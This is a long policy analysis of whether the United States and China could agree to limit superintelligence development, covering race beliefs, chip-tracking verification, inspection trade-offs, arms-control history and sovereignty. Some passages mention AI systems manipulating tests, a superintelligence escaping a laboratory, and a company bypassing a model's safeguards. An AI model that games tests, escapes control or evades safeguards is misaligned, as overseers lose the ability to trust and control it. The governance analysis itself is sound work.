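American fear of an AI race with China dates from 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. That year, according to Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks. He asked for billions of dollars in government funding to keep up, and one official later concluded that the claim about China was a sales pitch. Under President Biden, officials came to believe that AGI might be close and that whichever country built it first would gain a lasting advantage. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China proposed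 an American Manhattan Project to build AGI first.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, has argued in several works that this picture of China is wrong. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He and Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that most of China's influential policy advisers did not expect AGI soon, and that its leaders had not made AGI a national target. They argued that the real race to AGI is between American companies, which use the threat of a Chinese AGI to justify it.

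Official policy mostly supports them. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, aims to spread AI through industry to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. According to a Transformer article, the initiative doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The article draws on a paper that its writer co-wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and two others. The five-year plan of March 2026 does promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but the Chinese term can also mean AI with many uses. China's economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which transformed economies over decades and gave no country a decisive victory.

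Official documents would not reveal a secret programme. But with present methods such a programme would need an enormous amount of compute, and Transformer reports that the government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's compute. Rendall and colleagues add that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Beijing has shown signs of more caution, however. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons.

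Spending is harder to interpret. Transformer compares the roughly $2 billion the Chinese developer Zhipu AI had raised with the $13 billion Microsoft alone had invested in OpenAI, but one company is a small sample. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* also cites the state-owned Bank of China's announcement of 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) in investment. That money was meant for the whole AI industry over five years, so it is weak evidence about superintelligence. Low spending may also reflect what Chinese companies can afford and which chips they can buy. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that with fewer advanced chips and less capital, it would not make sense for them to bet everything on scale. If that is the reason, they might spend more once they had the chips.

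The best evidence on the other side is that the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Some prominent Chinese scientists, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, think that AGI will need a body and experience of the physical world, which suggests a different and perhaps slower route than the American one. But according to an article published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Chinese laboratories are "doggedly in pursuit" of American models and would probably be able to follow closely if an American laboratory reached superintelligence. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled AI races, one between companies and the other between the superpowers.

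Much of this disagreement is about what counts as a race. There is good evidence that Chinese companies want to build very advanced AI and are not far behind, and this is enough to explain why American officials are afraid to slow down alone. But the public evidence does not show that the Chinese government has made superintelligence a national goal and is organising the country to reach it first.

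Correcting the stronger belief, that Beijing is determined to build superintelligence first, would matter more for a treaty. If Washington holds that belief, it will expect Beijing to refuse a treaty or cheat on it, and may not propose one. But a government that has not staked its future on superintelligence gives up less by agreeing to delay it.

Talk of a race with China also serves commercial interests. In 2024, opponents of a California bill on AI safety testing warned that it would let China take the lead. Biden's officials cited the race to justify limiting chip exports, and Trump's advisers cited it to justify selling American technology as widely as possible. The claim deserves suspicion because it has been used to support opposite policies, but it could still be true even if people profit from making it. Both Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rendall and colleagues say the greater danger is that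 the claim could become true. If American policy assumes a race, China may feel forced to join it, and evidence that would have corrected the belief in 2025 would no longer apply.

### Whether the other side would refuse any agreement

Statements by the American and Chinese governments give each side reason to expect the other to refuse to cooperate. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), an Associated Press report published a week before Xi's visit to Washington, described each government as seeing the other as the problem. Trump argued that regulation would help China overtake the United States. American officials had accused China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models, and China had accused the United States of wanting a monopoly of the AI industry. When Amodei called for a slowdown in his essay, China's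 foreign ministry condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a Cold War playbook.

The same governments and newspaper also called for cooperation that week. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a security conference in Beijing that the two countries "should go ahead and build up" a dialogue on AI. Global Times' *China-US collaboration in AI not an option but an imperative* (2026) argued that no country could deal with the risks alone. Less than two weeks after the foreign ministry's attack on Amodei, the governments announced their dialogue and incident channel, so hostile statements were a poor guide to whether the two governments would agree on small measures.

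The United States and China have agreed on AI risks before. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) notes that at the first AI summit in 2023, both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm through misuse or loss of control. Both also supported a UN General Assembly resolution on AI in 2024. China did not join the governments' statement at that year's Seoul summit, but the Chinese company Zhipu joined the companies' safety pledges there. Researchers cooperate more readily than governments. According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), American and Chinese researchers work together more than researchers from any other two countries, and some of that work is on AI safety.

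These agreements disprove the belief that the other side would never agree to anything. But none of them required either country to give up anything it wanted, so they don't test the belief that the other side would never accept a limit on its own development. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, observed before the September summit that the leaders had signed nothing on AI when they met in May. As far as the public record shows, neither government has offered the other a specific limit, so neither has had to accept or refuse one. The nearest thing to a refusal came from the United States, when Kratsios rejected global governance of AI in New Delhi. Chinese officials sound more willing, but China has less to lose by being willing while it is behind, because a limit would slow the United States most.

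Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, because each side needs only enough confidence that the other is also constrained. If so, a rival's untrustworthiness does not by itself rule out an agreement.

### What surveys show about how each side sees the race

Ordinary people are also unsure who is ahead. The Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 American adults in late June. Seth and Quaggin reported in the South China Morning Post that 36% thought China was more advanced in developing AI, 12% named the United States, 18% thought the two were equal and 33% were not sure. *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the 18,000 people whom the polling company Public First questioned in 15 countries thought China led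 on AI capability, though China did worse on trust.

American companies build the most capable models, so the respondents who named China as the leader are mistaken if they meant model capability. But they may have been thinking of factories, robots or cheap models that anyone can download. An American who believes that China is already ahead may well see any slowdown as surrender.

Knowing more about AI does not seem to weaken Americans' wish to lead in it. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that people more familiar with AI applications rated American leadership as more important, even after the researchers controlled for sex, education and age. This is weak evidence against the simple theory that the race is popular because people are uninformed, since a person can use a chatbot every day and know nothing about Chinese policy.

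Fewer surveys cover Chinese opinion. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international AI regulation to national regulation. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, and Americans had no clear preference, so the two publics whose governments matter most were among the least enthusiastic about international rules. Both are more open to cooperation in general. *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing* (Kafura, 2026) found that more than half of Americans support cooperation and engagement with China. China Focus' *Threat and Opportunity* reports that the Chinese public broadly regards the United States as a threat but still sees room to cooperate.

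None of these surveys asked people in both countries whether the other government was trying to build superintelligence first, or whether it would keep to a limit. They therefore cannot show how common the first two beliefs are, and they provide even less evidence about the few officials whose beliefs would decide the matter.

### Whether anyone could write the terms

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has published a draft of a global AI treaty, though some sceptics object that nobody knows what such a treaty would contain. David Manheim, who works on policy for catastrophic risks, argues more generally that states with a clear and largely shared goal can start negotiating before they know the rules, because they work the rules out by negotiating. On this view, states must first face a common danger and be able to verify and enforce an agreement. Manheim thinks experts have confirmed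 that both conditions are met.

Manheim supports this with two comparisons. In 2021 the members of the World Health Organization agreed that they urgently needed a treaty on pandemics, but they never agreed on what it should achieve. Some governments wanted fairer access to vaccines, while others wanted stronger health systems or more reliable supply chains. The treaty text ended up long, with hardly any firm commitments. In nuclear arms control, by contrast, governments shared the goal of avoiding nuclear war and built up a set of treaties over decades. They banned most nuclear tests in 1963, restricted the spread of the weapons in 1968 and began to limit the superpowers' missiles in 1972. Each treaty dealt with part of the problem, and governments negotiated another when a new concern arose.

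For AI, the shared goal would be that nobody builds superintelligence until it is safe. Governments would still have to decide which chips to track, how to measure dangerous capabilities and whether to ban systems that already exist. Manheim argues that a treaty can include a procedure for updating its rules, as many treaties do, so governments don't need to settle every question before they sign.

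The argument is a good reply to people who want a finished text before talks begin. It is less convincing about what happens next, because it depends on a shared goal, and whether governments share one is in dispute. The American government has announced a goal of "global dominance" in AI, and a treaty to stop anyone from winning would conflict with it. Agreement on a general goal can also hide a disagreement. Two governments may both want superintelligence to be safe, while one thinks its own laboratories can make it safe and the other does not.

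Manheim's nuclear example also shows that a shared goal may not be enough. Manheim acknowledges that the Soviet Union answered the Baruch Plan with a proposal that had the same aim, but that the two sides could not agree on how to achieve it. The treaty to restrict the spread of nuclear weapons came more than twenty years later. Manheim considers the world lucky that nuclear weapons were slow to build in those years, and AI developers may not give governments as much time.

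The subject matter is also harder to define. Instruments can detect a nuclear explosion, so negotiators could ban tests without agreeing on what makes a bomb dangerous. Whether an AI system is unsafe is partly a matter of judgement, and researchers who study the same system can disagree. Negotiators could limit training compute instead, but any limit would favour some developers over others. Governments would find out how much they had to give up when they negotiated the details that Manheim would leave until later.

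### Understanding the danger and still saying no

The blogger Dave Friedman thinks Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a US-China agreement, relies too heavily on the idea that mistaken beliefs are the main obstacle and that governments will become more willing to accept limits as they learn more. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, he criticises the suggestion in the plan's supporting material that the Chinese Communist Party does not yet appreciate the importance of superintelligence and will change its position when it does. He argues that this suggestion treats disagreement as a lack of information.

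Chinese leaders might fully understand the danger and still prefer a less capable AI industry that they control to a more capable one that they share. An international project could expose sensitive research, restrict the armed forces and weaken the Party's hold on the country. Friedman points out that the Party considers technological self-reliance essential to its own security, and that official policy supports international work on safety while remaining strongly committed to sovereignty.

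Even when both governments share a fear, they must still agree on how to divide the gains and losses. Plan A would make an agreement attractive to China by giving it access to algorithms and time for its companies to catch up. Friedman expects Washington to reject those terms. Beijing would see terms that preserved a large American lead as containment. If no division suits both, the obstacle is a conflict of interest. By Friedman's account, Plan A's writers individually put the chance that it happens at between 3% and 15%, and they estimate a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years.

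Public opinion in the United States gives Friedman's view some support. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, yet they were split on whether to slow down and risk falling behind.

But Friedman shows only that informed Chinese leaders might refuse, not that the present leaders are informed. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke report that most policy advisers did not expect AGI soon, which fits the AI Futures Project's reading better. An adviser who thinks superintelligence is decades away has little reason to bargain over it, but might think differently after seeing it come closer. Independence would also be worth less than Friedman implies if the danger is as great as advocates fear. A superintelligence that escaped from an American laboratory would threaten China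 even if China had full control of its own AI. Chinese leaders would therefore have to compare a shared project with an unrestricted American race, as well as with independence in a stable world.

The two readings are compatible. Leaders' beliefs about the technology affect whether they think an agreement is worth discussing, and their interests affect which terms they would accept. Ignorance could keep them from negotiating, and correcting it could lead them to negotiate and then find that they want different things.

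### The missile gap

During the Cold War, the United States overestimated the Soviet Union's missile force. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested a missile that could reach the United States, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans concluded that their country was falling behind. American intelligence estimated in 1958 that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles within about two years and 500 soon afterwards. Senator John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 presidential campaign.

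American satellites began to photograph Soviet territory in August 1960, and by September 1961 intelligence analysts had cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The Soviet Union had far fewer operational missiles than the United States, probably about four.

Whether the belief that the Soviet Union led in missiles was a misperception, meaning an error that available evidence would have corrected, depends on who held it. President Eisenhower doubted the gap because secret U-2 spy flights had found few signs of missiles. But the flights had covered only part of the Soviet Union, so analysts could not rule out missiles elsewhere. The public and most politicians knew nothing of the photographs. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles and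 bombers, produced the highest estimates. Rendall and colleagues see a similar pattern in AI, where companies with inside knowledge and an interest in competition warn about China.

The arms race did not slow after satellites provided better evidence of Soviet forces, so ignorance was probably not its main cause. Kennedy's government learned within months of taking office that there was no missile gap, but the United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union were in conflict over Berlin and over influence in much of the world, and each wanted forces that could survive an attack by the other. Friedman's reading fits these real conflicts of interest better.

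Revealing the truth may even have made things worse for a time. In October 1961 the American government announced that it was far ahead, and Khrushchev learned that his bluff had failed. A year later he put missiles in Cuba, partly to make up for Soviet weakness. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union had more land-based intercontinental missiles than the United States.

The mistake helped create political support for a large American build-up, which gave the Soviet Union a stronger reason to catch up, much as in Jervis's spiral. The satellites that corrected the mistake later helped with arms control. When the two countries first agreed to limit their missiles in 1972, they still distrusted each other, but each could count the other's launchers from space. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. A satellite can photograph a data centre, but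 it can't show what the computers inside are training.

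## Fear of cheating and fear of inspection

Someone has to enter a data centre or install equipment there to learn what its computers are training. Without such checks, a state may keep an agreement while its rival cheats, but accepting them means letting the rival's experts into buildings that hold some of the state's most valuable technology. A government may refuse inspectors to hide a violation or to keep out spies, and outsiders often can't tell which.

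Spies have more to gain from AI than from most weapons. An inspector cannot acquire a missile by examining it, but anyone who copies a trained AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, has the model. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the top openly available models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

### Why arms control is rare

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman built a general theory on this double fear. They argue that arms control agreements are rare because monitoring has to reveal enough to expose cheating, but not so much that the inspected state becomes easier to attack or coerce. This difficulty can prevent an agreement even when two rivals could cut their forces in step and keep the same balance of power for less money.

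Suppose a state must see 60% of its rival's forces to be confident of catching a serious violation, but the rival is dangerously exposed once anyone sees 40%. No level of inspection would then suit both, and they may fail to agree even if neither plans to cheat and both would prefer to stop arming.

This makes inspection less effective at overcoming distrust than it seemed in the stag hunt described earlier. There, mutual restraint was worth 10 to each state and racing alone was worth 8, so a state that trusted its rival would hold back. If each state loses security worth 3 by being inspected, mutual restraint is worth only 7, so racing alone becomes the better choice and the stag hunt turns into a prisoner's dilemma.

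Coe and Vaynman found the trade-off in three arms races that together account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries: Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War of 1991, the rivalry of the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. Iraq shows how each fear can strengthen the other. UN inspectors had to confirm that it had given up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Iraq obstructed them, and many governments concluded that it was hiding weapons. It had destroyed most of its banned weapons in 1991, but it had reason to fear what the inspectors might learn about its armed forces and leaders. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspection operation to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications.

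### What inspectors would have to check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that the computing a state declares follows the rules, and that the state has no undeclared large-scale computing. A cooperative state can help with the first task by opening its sites. The second is harder even for an honest state, because it has to prove that no such computing exists anywhere on its territory.

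Most proposals begin with chips, whose production is the easiest thing to observe. The few factories that make advanced AI chips depend on a few suppliers of memory and circuit-printing machines. Barnett notes that new ways of making chips have taken decades to mature, so a rival industry is unlikely to appear unnoticed. Inspectors at a factory could count the chips that leave it, but they would learn almost nothing about the AI that people train on them.

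Chips are harder to track after they are sold, though a few companies own most of them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Smuggled chips are the main gap in the records. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a paper from the American think tank CNAS, cites news reports that tens to hundreds of thousands of chips were smuggled in 2024.

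Large data centres are easy to see from outside. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* uses satellite and permit data to cover 86 sites, which hold an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) advises inspectors to concentrate on chips. Covert data centres may be hard to detect, and developers are learning to train one model across several sites, so a search for very large buildings could miss the relevant chips.

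It is much harder to tell what the chips are doing. The same chip can train a new model or answer users' questions with an old one, and inspectors need some information about the work itself to tell which. That work includes the methods that companies and governments most want to protect, so the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe is most severe here.

Research is the hardest activity to check, because a few people can work out a better training method without a large building or an unusual supply of electricity. Inspectors would have to rely on interviews and whistleblowers. Barnett sees one advantage for inspectors in how few researchers can push the most advanced AI forward, since a government would struggle to recruit them into a secret programme unnoticed. Inspectors would lose that advantage if AI systems could do the research themselves.

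### The limits in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

The institute's draft agreement turns these checks into numbers. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set two thresholds for the number of operations in a training run. They also forbid anyone to keep more computing power than 16 H100 chips outside monitored sites. The H100 is an AI chip made by the American company Nvidia, and analysts use it as a unit for comparing chips of different kinds. It performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of capacity, 16 of them would take the following times to reach each threshold:

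| Size of training run | Rule in the draft | Time needed by 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring | Up to 18 days |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Approval and monitoring | 18 days to 5 years |
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited | More than 5 years |

The chip limit supports the training limit because anyone with few enough chips to escape monitoring would need about five years to exceed the training limit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect companies and universities. Phones and laptops contain no such chips, but some critics fear that the monitoring could grow into mass surveillance.

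The prohibition is strict. It starts at 10²⁴ training operations, a tenth of the level at which European law presumes a systemic risk. Several existing models exceed that limit, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using these models, but nobody could train another above the limit. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous, and because better methods will make models trained with 10²⁴ operations more capable than such models are today.

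To find the chips, the draft combines sales records, compulsory reporting, monitoring of power use, whistleblowers, intelligence gathering and challenge inspections, in which one party demands access to a site it suspects. The United States and China would each run their own checks on the other, so neither would have to rely on an international agency's findings. But the people asking to see a state's data centres would work for its main rival. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their proposal.

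### The ready methods are the intrusive ones

Scher and Thiergart found in 2024 that most verification methods would need years of research and development before governments could use them, but that wider access for inspectors could often make up for missing technology.

| Method | What the visiting side learns | Readiness in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Layout of the site and number of chips | Usable immediately |
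| Interviews and whistleblowers | Whatever the people know | Strong precedents |
| Chips report their own location | Perhaps only the general area | Needs chips with better protection against tampering |
| Limits on connections between groups of chips | How the chips are wired, but no code | Probably minor changes to existing technology |
| Secure processor beside each chip | Whether the work matches its description | One version could take under two years to design and test |
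| Repeating part of the declared work | Little, if both sides trust the facility | Needs a secure facility that both sides trust |

The inspection methods available now require people to walk through buildings and ask questions, which is what a state afraid of spies least wants. Most of the methods that would reveal less cannot yet withstand a determined government's attempts to evade them. A treaty signed now would therefore need much more openness than one signed after several years spent developing those methods.

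Engineers hope to narrow the trade-off between detecting cheating and protecting secrets with less intrusive methods, such as checking where chips are. A chip could prove its rough location by answering signals from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be less than 150 kilometres from the server. A rival would learn which region the chip is in without learning anything about the work it is doing.

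Limits on connections can restrict training without preventing ordinary use, because chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions send out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart describe a group of 128 chips with fast links to each other and very slow links to the outside. The group could serve customers but could not contribute efficiently to a large training run elsewhere, and an inspector could confirm this by examining the cables without seeing any code.

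Progress since 2024 is hard to judge. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and contributed to Plan A, estimated in July 2026 that the equipment the plan needs would take one to two years to prepare. He had recently recommended grants to organisations developing this equipment, so his estimate is informed but not neutral. IFP, an American think tank, still recommends faster development of verification technology to the US government.

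### The chips that Plan A would miss

Under Plan A, both countries would take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones and move them to licensed data centres that the other side may audit. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in data centres too big to hide, and manufacturers' customer records would lead to most of the others.

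The missing 1.5% is equivalent to hundreds of thousands of H100 chips. *Largest AI Data Center*, an analysis by Epoch AI, puts the world's stock on 31 March 2026 at the equivalent of 20.2 million H100s, and 1.5% of that is about 300,000. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the world's computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that pace, the stock would have reached about 38 million H100 equivalents by early December, and the missing share about 570,000.

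How many of these hidden chips one rival might hold depends on where they are. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. If each country could not account for 1.5% of its chips, then on the March figures China would have about 30,000 hidden chips and the United States about 220,000, so the same percentage would worry Beijing more than Washington. If all 300,000 were in China, they would equal about a quarter of the 1.16 million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies held at the end of 2025, according to an Epoch AI estimate quoted in *Visualising the AI buildout + Personal News*.

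Even 30,000 H100s could break the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's limit of 10²⁴ operations in 23 hours if they worked together at 40% of capacity, and 300,000 could do so in just over two hours. These are minimum times because they assume that all the chips are in one efficient network. Still, finding 98.5% of the chips would not by itself prevent a prohibited training run.

Plan A accepts this because the AI Futures Project estimates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to build an AI so powerful that its owner could dominate everyone else. Progress in AI depends heavily on compute, and the hidden project would have a tiny fraction of what the legal ones had. The AI Futures Project concludes that the two countries should get what they want from the agreement, above all a solution to the problem of controlling AI, within a decade or two. It sets the same deadline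 because the agreement could collapse for political reasons, and because better chips and methods could one day let a computer no bigger than a university's train a dangerous system.

The decade is a forecast and is less certain than the chip count. It would be shorter if discoveries from the legal projects reached the hidden one, or if AI research needed less compute than it does in the model. Delay would also increase the number of missing chips. If the stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, 1.5% of it will be more than four million chips at the end of 2028. A hidden project would still trail the legal ones by the same proportion, but it could train far larger models than it could now.

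Governments can also know that they have found 98.5% of the chips only if they know the total to within about 1.5%. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* relies on company earnings, disclosures, analysts' reports and news coverage, so its estimates are unlikely to be that precise. Governments with access to the factories' records could get a more precise total, at least for chips made in factories that cooperated from the start.

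### Cheaper training and a closing window

Inspectors can infer less from a count of chips each year as training methods improve. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model would take 10²⁶ operations to train today. Training it would take only 10²⁴ operations after just over four years of progress at the slower rate, or less than 14 months at the faster one. Sixteen H100 chips perform about 2 × 10²³ operations in a year, which would be enough to train the model after about six years of progress at the slower rate, or 18 months at the faster one.

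Governments could keep lowering the limits, but they would then have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips. The draft agreement and Plan A therefore also try to slow the improvement of methods. Limits on chips are the easiest part of an agreement to inspect, but their effectiveness then depends on restricting research, which is the hardest part to inspect. A reader of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the scenario that sets out Plan A, objected that researchers would probably discover an algorithm efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware. Another reader replied that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of compute. If so, limits on chips would slow research too, but the estimate is disputed, and a single breakthrough could still come from the 10% that doesn't need large amounts of compute.

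Barnett argues that some of these changes are close to irreversible. Nobody can withdraw a better training method once researchers know it. A state could not easily prove that it had deleted every copy of a dangerous model. A model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, so inspectors would have to watch far more places once it had been trained. By contrast, a government that refuses inspection today can accept it later. Barnett therefore wants governments to act now to preserve the ability to restrain AI, even if they have not decided to use it.

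Growth in the stock of AI chips would help inspectors somewhat. Barnett considers new chips much easier to track than those already sold, and Epoch AI notes that the last two years of shipments make up a large majority of all compute. If the stock grows 2.6-fold a year, about 62% of the world's AI compute would be in chips tracked from the start one year after inspectors begin work at the factories. After two years the figure would be 85%, though the older, untracked chips would still exist.

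Barnett, Scher and Thiergart all published through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt to AI development, so they have a reason to present verification as both possible and urgent. Their admission that most methods are unfinished is more credible because it weakens their case.

### Sites that governments will not open

Military and intelligence sites may stay closed to inspectors whatever the technology. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026) reported in May that the White House had approved a secret request for $9 billion to buy advanced AI chips for American spy agencies. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the price of an H100 at $40,000, and the draft agreement's figure works out at about $31,000, so the money would buy between 225,000 and 290,000 H100s.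 One country's intelligence agencies could own almost as many chips as are expected to go untracked worldwide under Plan A, based on the March stock.

These agencies seem very unlikely to admit Chinese inspectors. Yet if they stay outside the agreement, China cannot rule out that they are training AI systems that the agreement forbids. Barnett points out that the same difficulty arises even when a state has no secret programme, because its rival still needs a way to check. Some governments would also resent inspection as a loss of authority, even if it revealed nothing.

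One answer is to allow limited inspections of such sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member demand an inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but the host may cover sensitive equipment and restrict where inspectors go. No member demanded one in the treaty's first 25 years, so the procedure remains untested between rivals. Barnett mentions a cruder last resort, in which states switch off or disconnect their chips and let the other side confirm that the chips have no power. Inspectors would learn nothing about the work the chips had done, but armed forces that depend on AI would have to operate without it.

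### What the START inspections achieved

Nuclear arms treaties show that rivals can accept inspection of their most dangerous weapons. The Soviet Union, which had long refused foreign inspectors, agreed to them for medium-range missiles in 1987 and for long-range ones in the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991. Its successor, New START, took effect in 2011, limiting the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowing each side 18 inspections a year.

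New START's inspection procedures gave inspectors the warhead count they needed and little else. At a missile base, the inspectors chose a missile, and their hosts showed them its warheads under covers so that they could count the warheads without learning their design. The two sides completed 328 inspections under the treaty. This is good evidence that the right technique can let one side learn what it needs to know without the other having to reveal more than it can accept.

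The technique is harder to copy for AI. Inspectors could check a limit on warheads by counting them under their covers, but counting covered chips would not show whether the chips were doing permitted or forbidden work. A small violation also mattered less in the nuclear case, because each side had hundreds of missiles, many of them on submarines, and a rival that hid ten more could not have escaped retaliation. If the first superintelligence gave its owner a lasting advantage, one hidden project could matter more than all the facilities that inspectors had approved.

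New START expired in February 2026 even though its inspections had worked well. The United States and Russia stopped the inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023 amid the war in Ukraine. Astral Codex Ten cites this history as a reason to expect that an AI agreement would also last for a limited time.

### A pact between states that distrust each other

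Shlomit Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues that perfect verification is impossible, and that a pact need only make detection likely enough, and the consequences of cheating serious enough, that each state prefers to comply.

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a state gains 2 by racing while its rival holds back. If inspectors have a 50% chance of catching it, a penalty above 4 makes cheating a loss on average. If they have only a 20% chance, the penalty must be above 10. Parties that can agree on harsher penalties can therefore accept weaker inspection and avoid the most intrusive checks.

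Penalties deter cheating only if they come in time, so sanctions may not stop a government that expects to have superintelligence before they take effect. Wagman's proposal addresses this by requiring action earlier. The two countries would agree in advance on warning signs, rather than on a permanent speed limit, and on which steps in development must slow or stop when the signs appear. The signs include AI systems doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, increasingly skilful attempts by AI systems to manipulate tests, sharp advances towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities, and unusual increases in compute use.

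This narrows what the two governments have to agree on, since they can continue to differ over surveillance, censorship and military AI, but the problem of access remains. Wagman acknowledges that independent evaluators inside companies would not settle matters between rival states, because Washington and Beijing would each still need to know that the other was complying. Most of the warning signs are visible only to people who can study a laboratory's unreleased models and see how its staff work. The sign a rival is most likely to notice from outside is a surge in the use of compute.

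## Fear of losing national sovereignty

A government might refuse an AI treaty because it does not want outsiders to decide what its laboratories may build, even if inspectors could check every chip without learning any secrets. Politicians usually call such outside control a loss of sovereignty. In debates about AI, the word has three meanings, and a state can gain sovereignty in one sense while losing it in another.

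Legal sovereignty is a state's right to obey only the rules it has accepted. Practical autonomy is its ability to decide and act without depending on others. AI sovereignty is a country's control over what it needs to make and run AI. Legal scholar Kevin Frazier's *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty* (2025) lists these needs as data, compute, talent and energy, together known as the "AI stack".

Suppose a small country chooses to run its tax office on a foreign company's AI model. Its legal sovereignty is intact, but its practical autonomy is weak if the company or the company's government can switch the model off. The country could gain some AI sovereignty by building its own data centre, though it would still depend on whoever supplied the chips. A treaty that capped the size of training runs would restrict what the country could legally do, but might not affect the tax office.

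### Kratsios in New Delhi

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, used all three meanings of sovereignty in one speech at the New Delhi summit in February 2026 (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He began with legal sovereignty, repeating that the United States totally rejects global governance of AI and urging other governments to avoid international efforts that are "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination".

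"Real AI sovereignty", he said, means "owning and using best-in-class technology" to benefit one's people. Since no country can build the whole stack alone, he advised governments to adopt the best available parts at once, and offered American ones: "They build it; it's yours." He also said that "strategic autonomy alongside rapid AI adoption" was achievable and necessary for independent nations.

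Each of these claims may be reasonable, but Kratsios objected to global governance because of who would make the rules, and the remedy he offered was equipment. A country could buy American data centres and also sign a treaty, or do neither. Owning the equipment also doesn't give a country much autonomy if the supplier can withhold the next version.

On 12 June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic that its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, would be subject to export controls everywhere outside the United States and for every foreigner inside it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), officials acted after another company claimed to have bypassed Mythos's safeguards. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 altogether. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that the strategy behind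 the American export programme was "no longer relevant to decision makers" in Washington.

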